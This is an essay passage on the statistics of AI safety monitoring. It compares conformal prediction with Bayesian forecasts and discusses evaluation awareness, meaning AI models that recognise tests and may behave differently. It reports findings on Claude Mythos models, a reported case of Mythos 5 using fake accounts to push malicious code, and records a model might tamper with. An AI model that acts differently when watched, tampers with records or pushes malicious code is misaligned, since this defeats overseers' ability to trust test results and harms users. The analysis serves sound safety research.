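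A prediction set discards probabilities that a later stage may need. Suppose a first monitor gives an output a 3% probability of being severe, and a second then finds evidence that is ten times as likely for a severe output as for a harmless one. Bayes' theorem raises the probability to 24%, enough to justify a review. If the first monitor had passed on only the set "harmless", the second would have had no probability to update.

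Guarantees for separate stages also weaken when combined. If an AI agent carries out a task in ten steps and each step has a 99% conformal set, all ten sets contain the truth with a probability of at least 90%. For 100 steps, the permitted miss rates add up to 100%, so nothing is guaranteed for the whole task. An analyst can avoid this by treating each complete task as one calibration case and calibrating the prediction of its final outcome, but outcomes for whole tasks may be slow to collect.

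Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show problems can occur, not how often or how badly, and that a full probability model can require a lot of resources to build and maintain. They suggest testing a pipeline by changing the mix of inputs while keeping the distribution of outcomes given the inputs fixed, then measuring the loss from later decisions as well as coverage. In the severe-output example, the final calibration should be class-wise, because a marginal guarantee at the last step could still hold even if all 10 severe outputs were missed. Although final calibration can correct the wrong rate, it cannot recover suspicious features of an output that an earlier model did not use.

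### Models that suspect a test

Both methods usually rely on data from tests run before an AI system is released. Snell and Griffiths state that conformal methods require calibration data that represent the conditions of use. If the system can recognise tests, the data may not meet this requirement, because the system can behave differently during them.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is open to all users and has stronger safeguards against misuse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found these two to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledges that a model's ability to recognise tests affects the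 company's confidence in the model's safety.

Because a model can recognise a test without saying so, cheema also discusses what Anthropic found in the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

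Suppose an AI system uses its inputs to guess whether it is being tested, and classifies 95% of tests and 5% of real uses as tests. The total variation distance between tests and real use is then at least 0.9, so the bound on lost coverage lowers a conformal guarantee of 99% to at most 9%. Weighting the calibration cases would help little, because inputs typical of real use are rare in the tests.

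Coverage may hold even when the guarantee is lost. Test results may still be a good guide if the system behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. The evidence on newer models is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

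A Bayesian model fitted to the same tests is no safer. Suppose that under one theory, the system is equally safe in tests and in use, and harm in tests is practically impossible. Under a second theory, the system never causes harm in tests but does so in 1% of real uses. Every clean test record is equally probable under both theories, so a Bayesian who starts with 90% on the first and 10% on the second will still hold those probabilities after a million clean tests. The predictive probability of harm in the next real use therefore stays at about 0.1%, and a Bayesian who left out the second theory would put it near zero.

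Bengio and colleagues analyse a similar pair of theories, in which "harm" means either that harm occurred or that the system recorded it. The data cannot distinguish them while the recording works. Their guardrail keeps both theories if $a$ is small enough, so it can block actions that might tamper with the record. It could similarly keep the theory that a system misbehaves only outside tests, and use that theory's 1% probability of harm. This is an advantage over conformal prediction, which cannot represent such a suspicion, but the warning comes from the prior rather than the tests.

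Labelling a random sample of outputs from real use would help both methods. The sample would be exchangeable with the unlabelled outputs from the same period, even if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. This works only if people can recognise severe outputs, and severe examples would still be scarce. If one output in 1,000 is severe, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 severe outputs, enough for a 90% class-wise guarantee but not for a 99% one.

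### The conditions that decide

When a developer has hundreds of labelled severe outputs from real use, a wrong Bayesian model is the worse failure, because class-wise calibration can guarantee that people review nearly all severe outputs. The developer would then have no good reason to rely on the model's uncorrected probabilities. With calibration, a poor model would lead to extra reviews, which the developer can see and reduce.

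With only a handful of severe examples, marginal coverage is more dangerous than a Bayesian probability if someone presents it as evidence of safety. Both methods can miss all 10 severe outputs, but an audit can show that the Bayesian estimate of one in a million is wrong, while the 99% marginal coverage remains true despite the misses. Class-wise conformal prediction fails more safely because it sends every output to review. If there are too few reviewers for that, Bayesian probabilities can still rank the outputs usefully, even when they are too high or too low overall.

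When a system acts automatically and its mistakes are irreversible, however, a Bayesian probability that is far too low does more harm than a class-wise conformal set that is far too large, because the low probability lets the action go ahead and the large set stops it. This holds only if stopping is safe. An automated system that controls a power grid or a patient's ventilator may do serious damage by failing to act, so its developer has to compare the harm from both errors.

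If an AI system behaves differently in use than in tests, neither a conformal guarantee nor a Bayesian probability based only on the tests justifies removing human review. A Bayesian forecast is safer if it assigns meaningful probability to misbehaviour that the tests miss, but a forecast that rules out such misbehaviour is as vulnerable to it as the conformal guarantee.
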